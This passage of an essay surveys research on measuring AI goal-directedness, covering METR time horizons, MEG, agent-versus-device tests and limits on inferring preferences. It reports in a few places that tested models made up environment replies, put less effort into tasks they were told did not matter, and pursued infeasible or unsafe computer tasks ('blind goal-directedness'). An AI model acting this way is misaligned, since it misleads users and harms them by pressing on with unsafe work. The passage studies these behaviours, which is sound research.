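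The order of the options also caused errors. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" regardless of which outcome was listed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". This makes them left-goers on those questions. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the pattern as a way of expressing indifference when no neutral answer is available, because averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities more accurate. But averaging would also cancel out a plain bias toward one letter, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right. The pattern was less common in larger models.

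Asking for reasons can also change a model's judgement. Khan and colleagues had models compare cover letters that differed mainly in the cultural values they expressed. Asking for an explanation before the rating had an effect size of 0.77 when the letters differed in long-term versus short-term outlook, but only 0.015 when they differed in their attitude to hierarchy. Human judges are also known to change their judgements when they have to justify them.

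All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how often current models make the same mistakes. But they show that a model, like the boy at Stich's lemonade stand, can be unreliable in ways an observer can learn to predict.

### Tasks that take hours

Long tasks are a harder test than multiple-choice questions because there are more chances to go wrong. An agent that typed commands at random would fail almost at once. If a task takes a hundred steps and a single uncorrected error ruins it, even an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish only 37% of the time. Finishing half the time would require 99.3% accuracy per step.

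METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task AI models can complete. It times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the human time to the agent's chance of success. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish much faster than the people did. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)*, which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It attributed the gains mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

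METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. Whether it succeeded depended mostly on the task, and much less on luck. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded all six times on only about one task in 64.

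Models soon became too capable for the tasks to measure well. The collection that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or longer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR released a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

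The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5's horizon could then be anywhere from one hour to more than five. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

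Most of METR's tasks also come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, because AI capabilities vary so much between types of task. METR reports similar exponential trends in these areas but very different time horizons. It also warns that its human testers knew little about each project beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for an experienced employee.

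Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, which is messier. He relies on figures that companies published about their own use of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Naam's criticism matters a great deal for forecasts of when AI will automate research, but it doesn't support the idea that the output is random, since random typing would complete practically none of these tasks.

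### Competence without settled goals

AI systems' competence is more uneven than a single time horizon suggests. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Judgement seems to be a particular weakness. Newsroom America reports that models in METR's November tests had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Poor results can understate a model's abilities if it does not use them fully, but the pattern fits what reinforcement learning rewards.

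Today's leading models are partly rational in the instrumental sense. They often choose actions that serve a goal over many steps when the goal is clear and they have a way to check progress, but they do this less well when success is a matter of judgement.

In METR's tests, however, the goal comes from the instructions. An agent that repairs a program for four hours has shown that it can pursue a goal somebody gave it, but it may have no lasting goals of its own. *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* describes a system that chooses its aims erratically but is highly competent at pursuing whichever one it has. *Utility Engineering* looked for lasting preferences and found rankings that were consistent when the model had to choose, but at least some of them disappeared when it could decline. A model could also rank outcomes perfectly consistently and be very bad at bringing any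 of them about.

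## How can behaviour be tested for goal-directedness?

A success rate alone cannot distinguish the coin-flipper from the left-goer. It also doesn't show whether an AI agent that fails a task lacks the ability or has it but makes little use of it. Researchers have proposed several formulas to separate such cases, which differ mainly in what they compare the system with.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and considers two explanations. On the device explanation, the system follows an input-output rule that mentions no goal. On the agent explanation, it does whatever best serves some goal, apart from errors. The observer works out how probable the recorded behaviour would be on each explanation and combines the results with Bayes' rule. If the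 two explanations start out equally likely, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

A falling stone counts as a device because Newton's laws predict its curved path, while saying that it wants to reach the ground does not explain the curve. A network that plays Go well counts as an agent because "it wants to win" is a short description, while a mechanical one would be a huge list of weights. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the boundary, since its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state.

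They did not use the cheese world, but their formulas are easy to apply to it. Suppose a mover takes ten steps, five with the cheese on each side, and goes toward the cheese in four of those five steps on each side. A fair coin would produce this exact sequence of moves with probability 1/1024.

Under the agent explanation, the goal is cheese and the error rate is unknown. Orseau and colleagues treat every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and average over them. Every total from zero to ten successes then has the same probability, 1/11. Eight successes can come in 45 orders, so this sequence has probability 1/(11 × 45) = 1/495.

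The device explanation has separate odds of stepping left for each position of the cheese, and again all odds are equally likely. On each side, the six possible totals are therefore equally likely, and four successes in five steps can come in five equally likely orders, so the probability of any one order is 1/6 × 1/5 = 1/30. The probability for both sides together is 1/30 × 1/30 = 1/900.

The agent explanation therefore has a probability of 0.67 against the coin and 0.65 against the device. It is more probable than the device because it makes a more specific prediction. An agent that wants cheese should do about equally well on both sides, as this mover did, whereas the device's odds on one side are independent of its odds on the other.

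| Mover, over ten steps | Probability of "agent" against a fair coin | Probability of "agent" against a device |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper (three of five steps go left on each side) | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Left-goer | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 80% seeker | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Perfect seeker | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Avoider | 0.99 | 0.77 |

The avoider does as well as the perfect seeker because the formula allows error rates of up to 100%, and so treats the avoider as an agent that wants cheese and always errs. Both explanations fit the coin-flipper badly, but the agent explanation comes out slightly ahead because it has only one unknown number, while the device explanation has two. An observer who didn't include a coin flip among the possible explanations would therefore lean toward calling a random mover an agent.

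More data would settle some of these comparisons much faster than others. If the 80% seeker kept the same rate for a hundred steps, the odds against the coin would be about 23 million to one. The odds against the device would be only five to one, which gives the agent explanation a probability of 0.84. A reflex that sends the mover toward the cheese produces the same steps as a desire for cheese, so the agent explanation can be more probable only if it is simpler.

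### Balloons in a grid

The advantage of simplicity grows in larger worlds, where a device needs a rule for many situations. Orseau and colleagues built a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and steered a triangle through it along different paths. Their devices reacted to the last move and the contents of the square ahead, which allows 24 situations and more than 10<sup>14</sup> possible fixed rules. Their agents had the goal of reaching one of the four balloons.

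Each explanation's score was the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the path. A lower score means a better fit, and each point lower multiplies the odds in that explanation's favour by about 2.7.

| Path | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Long detour to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
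| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Changing balloons on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds were almost 100,000 to one that it was an agent rather than a device that only reacted to its surroundings. The balloon was hard to reach, and such a device would have been unlikely to get there.

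The result depends heavily on what the observer assumes about an agent's goals. The path that started toward one balloon and then went to another has an agent score of 30.3 when the formula lets agents change goals occasionally. Without that allowance, the score is 92.1 and the path looks more like a device's. Orseau and colleagues also acknowledge that one might say the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but their list of goals contained only balloons, so the agent explanation could not include that goal.

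The calculation gave the random path a 92% probability of coming from a device. But the explanation that a fair four-sided die chose each of the hundred moves would have scored about 139, which is better than either the agent or the device explanation. If the die had been included as a third option with the same starting probability, it would have ended up with about 95%. The test assumes that every system is an agent or a device, with no separate category for systems that act at random.

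The result is a probability, so one half is an obvious threshold, but the probability depends on the starting probabilities and on the lists of goals and rules, which is why Orseau and colleagues call it subjective. In principle the observer could consider every computable rule, with more weight on those that take fewer bits to write down, though no computer can carry out that calculation exactly. Considering every rule would also allow a device explanation to contain a whole agent, in the form of a goal and a procedure for pursuing it. This adds only a fixed length to the description, which limits how far any amount of evidence can favour the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to slow programs as a partial remedy.

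*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) also compares two probabilities, those of producing a given policy by two different methods. The first method picks a policy at random. The second picks a reward function at random and then finds a policy that does nearly as well as possible by it. A policy's score is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to estimate such ratios in 10,000 small artificial worlds. The most useful clue was whether a policy chose to stay where it was, which high-scoring policies did less often.

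Xu and Rivera then tried the idea on Llama-2-7B, a small language model. They trained some copies with feedback on a single token per passage and others with feedback on every token. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell the two groups apart, even for copies trained on a different set of mathematics problems. This shows that the classifier can detect which kind of feedback a model received. Using it to measure goal-directedness also requires assuming that sparse feedback makes a model more goal-directed. The ratio has a natural threshold at 1, where both ways of generating the policy are equally likely, but choosing a different pair of ways moves the threshold.

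### Predicting better than chance

MacDermott and colleagues, who devised the cheese world, proposed a measure of how much a goal helps to predict behaviour, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Entropy here means unpredictability. For each average utility that a system could achieve, they find the policy that achieves it but is otherwise as random as possible. The randomness avoids adding assumptions about how the system works.

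In the cheese world, these policies have the same form as the softmax used by language models. The probability of action *d* when the cheese is at *s* is

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta U(d,s)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta U(d',s)}}$$

where *U* is the utility of the result, and *β* is a number that acts like the inverse of the temperature. If *β* is zero, the policy is uniformly random. As *β* rises, the mover goes toward the cheese more reliably, and if *β* is negative, it tends to go away from it.

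The score comes from the value of *β* that predicts the system best. For a policy *π*,

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\ln \pi_\beta(D \mid s_D) - \ln \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here *D* stands for each decision, *s<sub>D</sub>* for the information available to the system at that decision, and *n<sub>D</sub>* for the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the choice, and subtracting the second removes the accuracy expected from random guessing.

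The 80% seeker's odds of going toward the cheese are four to one. The formula gives those odds when *e*<sup>2*β*</sup> is 4, so *β* is about 0.69. The average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A blind guess between two options averages −0.69, so the seeker scores the difference, 0.19. The perfect seeker and the avoider both score 0.69, because the goal predicts every step with certainty. The avoider's best *β* is infinitely negative. The coin-flipper scores 0. The left-goer also scores 0, despite being perfectly predictable, because no hypothesis about cheese predicts its steps better than chance.

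The score can also be read as the average evidence that a single decision provides for the goal over pure chance. Ten typical steps by the 80% seeker provide about 0.19 each, or 1.93 in total, which makes those steps about *e*<sup>1.93</sup> ≈ 6.9 times as likely from an 80% seeker as from a coin. Under the agent explanation of Orseau and colleagues, the same steps were only about twice as likely as under the coin, because that explanation spreads probability over all possible error rates.

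MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of MEG. One is that the score stays the same when a constant is added to all the utilities or when they are all multiplied by the same nonzero number. This matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. If they had fixed *β* at 1, as a simpler method would, doubling the utility of the cheese would have made the same mouse look more goal-directed.

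The second result is that the score is never below zero and can't exceed the sum of ln *n<sub>D</sub>* over all the decisions. The uniformly random policy always scores zero. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only best policy or the only worst one. The maximum grows with the number of decisions and options, so a score of 5 could be close to the maximum in a short task but far below it in a long one.

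The third property is that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect.

In one test of MEG, an agent has to cross a windswept grid of four rows and ten columns, from one top corner to the other, without falling off the cliff between them. The agent's score fell toward zero as it chose at random more often. The best policy's score for reaching the goal also fell when the goal was enlarged from one square to as many as four. The larger goal made the task easier, so more policies would have succeeded, and success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at the goal.

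When MacDermott and colleagues instead searched over many possible utility functions, the score stayed high. The agent headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that counted only those squares predicted its route better than the official goal did. Such a search is useful when nobody knows a system's goal, but the result depends on which goals the search includes. In the cheese world, adding the goal of ending on the left would raise the left-going agent's score from 0 to 0.69.

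MEG is a scale. A mover that reached the cheese 51% of the time would score about 0.0002, and the mathematics sets no threshold between that and 0.69 at which a system starts to have a goal. MacDermott and colleagues contrast MEG with a causal test by Kenton and colleagues. That test sorts systems into agents and non-agents, but someone must first label by hand which parts of the situation are mechanisms.

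### Ability and effort

On MEG, a mover with poor eyesight and a careless mover both get 0.19 if they reach the cheese 80% of the time. Other measures mix goals with ability even more thoroughly. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence, proposed in 2007, adds up a system's expected reward over every computable environment, giving simpler environments more weight:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

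*V* is the expected total reward in environment *μ*, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. No computer can calculate *K* in general, so people can only approximate the score. The score measures how well a system achieves goals across environments. A uniformly random policy would collect some reward by luck, so even a score of zero does not mark the absence of rationality.

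Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove ability from the measure. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use its capabilities and resources to achieve a given goal:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{best performance within its capabilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

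A system that acts at random scores 0, and one that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, even if it performs badly. A score above 1 would mean that the testers had underestimated the system's capabilities.

The formula requires an assumption about what each mover can do. If all five can see the cheese and move reliably, the best possible average utility is 1, and each mover's goal-directedness equals its average utility.

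| Mover | MEG | Capability-conditioned goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | 0 | 0 |
| Left-goer | 0 | 0 |
| 80% seeker | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Perfect seeker | 0.69 | 1 |
| Avoider | 0.69 | −1 |

If the 80% seeker misreads the position of the cheese one time in five and cannot do better, its goal-directedness rises from 0.6 to 1, while its MEG stays at 0.19. The avoider is at the top of the MEG scale and the bottom of the goal-directedness scale. A mover that could not detect the cheese at all would have no goal-directedness score, because its best performance would equal random performance and the formula would divide by zero.

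This measure has fixed endpoints at 0 and 1 but no threshold between them. It would also be a poor test of whether a system has any rationality, since a machine that made full use of very limited abilities would score 1.

### Building with blocks

To apply the formula to language models, Everitt and colleagues needed tasks that divide into parts. They used a simulated set of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block's height any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the true height. Two readings of a 10 cm block could easily differ by a centimetre, and averaging four readings would halve the typical error.

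In the information-gathering task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In a task meant to test cognitive effort, it was given the blocks' heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. A third task also required building the towers. There was a 20% chance that a random action would replace the model's chosen one, and a 20% chance that a Wikipedia extract would appear as a distraction. The last task combined the other three, so the model had to measure the blocks, plan the towers and build them.

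Everitt and colleagues measured capability by testing each part of a task separately. For the task of building the tallest tower from two blocks, they asked the model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose two random blocks make a 15 cm tower on average, the simulated builder averages 18 cm, and the model averages 17 cm. The model has achieved 2 cm of the 3 cm improvement over random choice that its capability allows, so its goal-directedness is about 0.67.

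The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models: three versions of Gemini from Google, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model attempted every task, and every part of a task, with 30 random seeds for each number of blocks. Models that reason at length before answering were difficult to test systematically because they often made up the environment's replies.

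Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the information-gathering and combined tasks. That gap was small enough to be due to chance. Several models made full use of their capabilities when they only had to divide blocks of known height.

The models' main weakness was measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it only had to report a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, then built without taking more. Three of its readings lay between 9.6 and 10.3 cm, too close together to rank the blocks. In another run, the same model measured the two most promising blocks four times each and built the tallest tower.

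Models often do worse in long conversations, which could have explained the drop. To check, Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models do the separate parts one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, although the conversation was at least as long. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings.

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when building was part of a larger task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. Models ranked similarly across the four tasks. The ranking also roughly matched how many readings each model took when estimating a single height, with Gemini 1.5 Flash again an exception. A further test checked whether a model would rebuild a tower of blocks that collapsed partway through construction. Those results fitted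 the ranking too, except for the Gemini models. The agreement suggests that the scores reflect something about the models and not just the details of one task, although every test used blocks.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its block towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model built much worse towers than its measuring ability would have allowed.

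Everitt and colleagues recognise that a model may be weighing the task against other aims from its training, such as giving short answers. A model that stops after one measurement might be pursuing brevity effectively, in which case its low score would reflect only how little weight it gave to building the towers. They also prompted the models to consider that their first arrangement might not be the best, because otherwise the models did not reliably look for another.

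### Later tests

No one appears to have published a replication of the block experiments on newer models. Later studies have used other tasks, and some help separate ability from effort in a different way.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate grids that it could see in full. It chose a best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect of a system that follows the goal and not the layout. But the model also went after things that only looked like goals. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model collected it in 17% of runs, and three quarters of the model's bad moves were toward the key.

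They then tested whether the model's bad moves made sense given how it represented the grid. They trained a separate small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. An agent with a mistaken map may be as goal-directed as one with a good map, so judging by behaviour alone would make this model look less goal-directed than it was. Some of these moves were probably right by chance, because two of the four directions are often equally good in an open grid. It is also unclear whether the model relied on the reconstructed map, because altering its internal activity changed its moves only when they altered every layer at once.

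The effect of discouragement also appeared on a wider range of tasks. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on work such as programming, summarising and creative writing. When told that the task was futile or meaningless, all five gave shorter and worse answers, as judged by another language model. Encouragement, including the offer of $1,000, had mixed effects. These models are of the same generation as those in the block tests, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

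Newer models can differ from people in how long they stick to a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes a task in which players could drop their current goal when a better one was available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each. GPT-5 was more persistent than people typically were and completed slightly fewer goals, an average of 37 compared with 39 for people. Persistence is treated as a sign of goal-directedness in the falling-tower test, but too much persistence made players less successful in this task.

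Persistence can also be unsafe. *Just Do It!?* (2025) defines "blind goal-directedness" as an agent's tendency to pursue a task regardless of whether it is feasible or safe. On a benchmark designed to measure this in agents that operate computers, the models showed an intention to act this way 81% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 63%, and several models, including GPT-5, were at 84% or more. Two small models carried out only about a fifth of what the benchmark counted as blind pursuit, which *Just Do It!?* attributes to limited ability rather than caution.

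## Can any test settle whether a system has goals?

Each of these measures compares a system's behaviour with a list of goals that somebody has chosen. If the list can include any goal, every system will count as pursuing one.

### The twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a robot that only twitches. Anyone can write a utility function that this robot maximises perfectly:

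$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot does } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The history *h* is everything that has happened to the robot so far. Grace (2021) restates Shah's argument and notes that others had made the same observation before him. Shah was disputing an argument about the dangers of AI, but his robot is a problem for any test of goals. The function for the left-goer in the cheese world gives one point for each step to the left. For the coin-flipper, we would have to wait until it had moved, then give a point for each step it took.

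An online reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, points out that every object in the universe maximises a function of this kind, which gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. The reply agrees with Shah that this does not make an object goal-directed, but argues that if it is a good idea to model something as a utility maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the modeller. It is a poor idea to model the twitching robot this way, because we need to know every twitch before we can write the function, and the function then adds nothing to what we know, much like the desires Dennett invented for the lectern.

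MacDermott and colleagues recognise the same problem in their own measure, MEG. If the list of goals is rich enough, any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for pursuing its own actions. So they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would not be very informative.

### Three readings of one mouse

Even a useful model can leave a system's goal undecided. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn about a person's wants from her behaviour without knowing how rational she is. They divide the explanation of a policy into two parts. A reward function scores each action in each situation, and a planner turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair of planner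 *p* and reward function *R* fits a policy *π* if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Many pairs fit the same policy. The perfect cheese seeker, for example, has at least three readings.

| Reading | Reward for stepping toward the cheese | Reward for stepping away | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cheese-lover | +1 | −1 | Takes the step with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational cheese-hater | −1 | +1 | Takes the step with the lowest reward |
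| Indifferent mover | 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and steps toward the cheese |

All three readings predict the same steps. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy, because some planner always ignores the reward and produces that policy anyway. Watching for longer does not help, since their proof already assumes that the observer knows the entire policy and so can predict everything the person will do.

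Watching an agent in other environments can help identify its goals if the observer knows that the agent is rational. A rational mouse that goes left might want the cheese there or might just like going left, and moving the cheese would show which. But moving the cheese can't distinguish a rational mouse that wants cheese from an anti-rational mouse that hates it. The anti-rational mouse chooses the worst action by its own reward, so it goes to the cheese wherever the cheese is, just as the rational mouse does.

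The difference matters to someone who wants to help the mouse, though not to someone who only wants to predict what it does. Suppose a helper must decide whether to give the mouse the cheese, which is worth +1 to a cheese-lover and −1 to a cheese-hater, with the signs reversed if it goes without. The mouse loses two units if the helper decides wrongly. If the helper tosses a coin, the average loss is one unit for either kind of mouse, and no other method has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem of this kind. If nothing is known about the reward function, then whatever the helper does, some possible reward function makes the loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

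### Why the simplest reading isn't the right one

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. This is the measure *K* used in the definition of universal intelligence.

Running the planner on the reward function in any pair that fits a policy generates that policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The indifferent reading is only slightly longer than that program, because it consists of the policy and an instruction to ignore rewards. A perfectly rational planner combined with Shah's trivial utility function is about as short, and so is the anti-rational version, which adds only two minus signs. All three are therefore among the simplest readings of any policy.

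For this result, Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little space. A program's length depends on the language, and someone could design one in which the sensible reading is a single character.

For the cheese seeker, no reading is simpler than the sensible one. For human beings, Armstrong and Mindermann expect some other reading to be simpler. Suppose a smoker wants to quit but keeps buying cigarettes. A simple reading is that she wants to do whatever she does. The sensible reading has to separate her wish to quit from her weakness of will and specify how strong each is in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods,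 and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's rationality would have to include such details. It would also have to include judgements about what counts as a mistake, which vary between cultures and can change when the question is reworded.

This second step is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the failure of many attempts to find a simple method. If it is right, sensible readings start at a large disadvantage. When each extra bit of program halves a reading's starting probability, a sensible reading that is only 20 bits longer than its rivals starts out about a million times less probable.

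Other ways of measuring simplicity don't solve the problem. If we penalise only complicated reward functions, which would count against the twitching robot's long list of twitches, the indifferent reading scores best because its reward is always zero. If we penalise only complicated planners, the trivial utility function scores best. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude all three simple readings, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other readings could divide the complexity in whatever proportion the rule required. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either.

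These results also limit what Orseau and colleagues' test can show about their Go network. The test counted the network as an agent because its goal was simpler to state than its weights. But the network's shortest mechanical description might instead be a procedure that searches for winning moves, and we can't use simplicity to decide whether to call that procedure a device or an agent.

### Assumptions that would help

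People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions. Even a weak one, such as that a mouse usually does better than chance by its own standards, rules out the anti-rational cheese-hater.

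Researchers in this field usually assume that people are rational apart from random noise, with better actions more likely than worse ones. MEG's model of behaviour is similar, but it also allows worse actions to be more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann think the usual assumption is too strong for people, whose mistakes are often systematic. Under that assumption, a hungry person who walks past the same bakery every day because she has forgotten it exists would seem not to like bread.

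A compromise is to learn the planner along with the reward. Shah described one such method on the podcast AXRP (2020), which assumes that a person has a planning module that takes in the environment and a reward function and produces a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt promising. It starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Choosing this starting point is itself a normative assumption, since starting from a nearly anti-rational planner would lead to the opposite reward.

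### Missing cheese and a stone

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Several of their examples target MEG, so we can check them against its formula.

In the first, there is no cheese in the grid, so no route is better than any other and wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, without some qualification, the definition makes every agent goal-directed toward anything outside its influence. But the formula gives every mouse a score of 0, which means no goal-directedness. Without cheese, every policy has the same utility, and the most random policy with that utility is flipping a coin, which predicts no better than chance. They acknowledge this in a footnote but reply that 0 is also the highest score available, which makes all behaviours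 equally goal-directed. The behaviours are equal only in that none of them is goal-directed at all by this measure.

The example does show that a system that scores 0 may have no goals, or may have goals that its behavior doesn't reveal. A mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid may want cheese very much. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since they describe MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals.

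Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the mouse with a stone that supposedly craves cheese. The stone can't move, so its best behaviour is no different from random behaviour. They accept that MEG may already exclude the stone, because a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect.

They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the result here depends on what it means to affect the utility, since the mouse's choices do lead to different states. But if those states have the same utility, MEG is 0 however we draw the diagram, for the same reason as in the empty grid. The score could be higher only if the utility also depended on something else, such as the direction from which the mouse entered the hole. They suggest that the capability-conditioned measure of Everitt and colleagues could handle such cases, but that measure gives no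 score in any of the three, just as it gave none to a mover that could not detect the cheese.

### Which cheese?

Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, food in general, or cheese now but not tomorrow. Adding a condition to a goal gives a new goal, and the mouse's behaviour may fit both equally well.

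The properties that MacDermott and colleagues prove for MEG don't solve this problem. If two goals require the same steps in every situation tested, they get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through some earlier state, it scores at least as high for pursuing the earlier state as for pursuing the outcome, provided that the search covers every utility function over each. For example, a mouse that wants to eat cheese must first reach the cheese's square, so it scores at least as high for pursuing the square as for pursuing the cheese. They see an advantage in this, because evidence of a goal for next week must already show up as evidence of a goal for tomorrow. But it also means that we can't tell from a high score for the square whether the mouse wants the square or the cheese.

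Rajcic and Søgaard also raise a practical problem that arises when there is a second mouse. If mouse B sees mouse A walk away from the cheese, A may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. B's best move depends on which it is, and A may be reasoning about B in the same way. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits what anyone can compute, but it doesn't settle whether there is a fact about A's goals.

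Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes only how well a formal model fits a system. This seems right, but it is less damaging to these measures than the paper's title suggests. Two people who agree on the target, the options and the formula will both calculate a MEG of 0.19 for the 80% seeker. Rajcic and Søgaard also say they are open to using such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state the assumptions and apply the measures in appropriate settings.

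### Can everything be an agent?

A mathematical version of Dennett's intentional stance raises a more general doubt. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist attributes to the system a goal, which is that some event happens at least once, and beliefs, represented by an imaginary environment that need not resemble the real one. If the system's policy makes the event as likely as possible in that imaginary environment, the theorist may treat the system as a rational agent with those beliefs and that goal.

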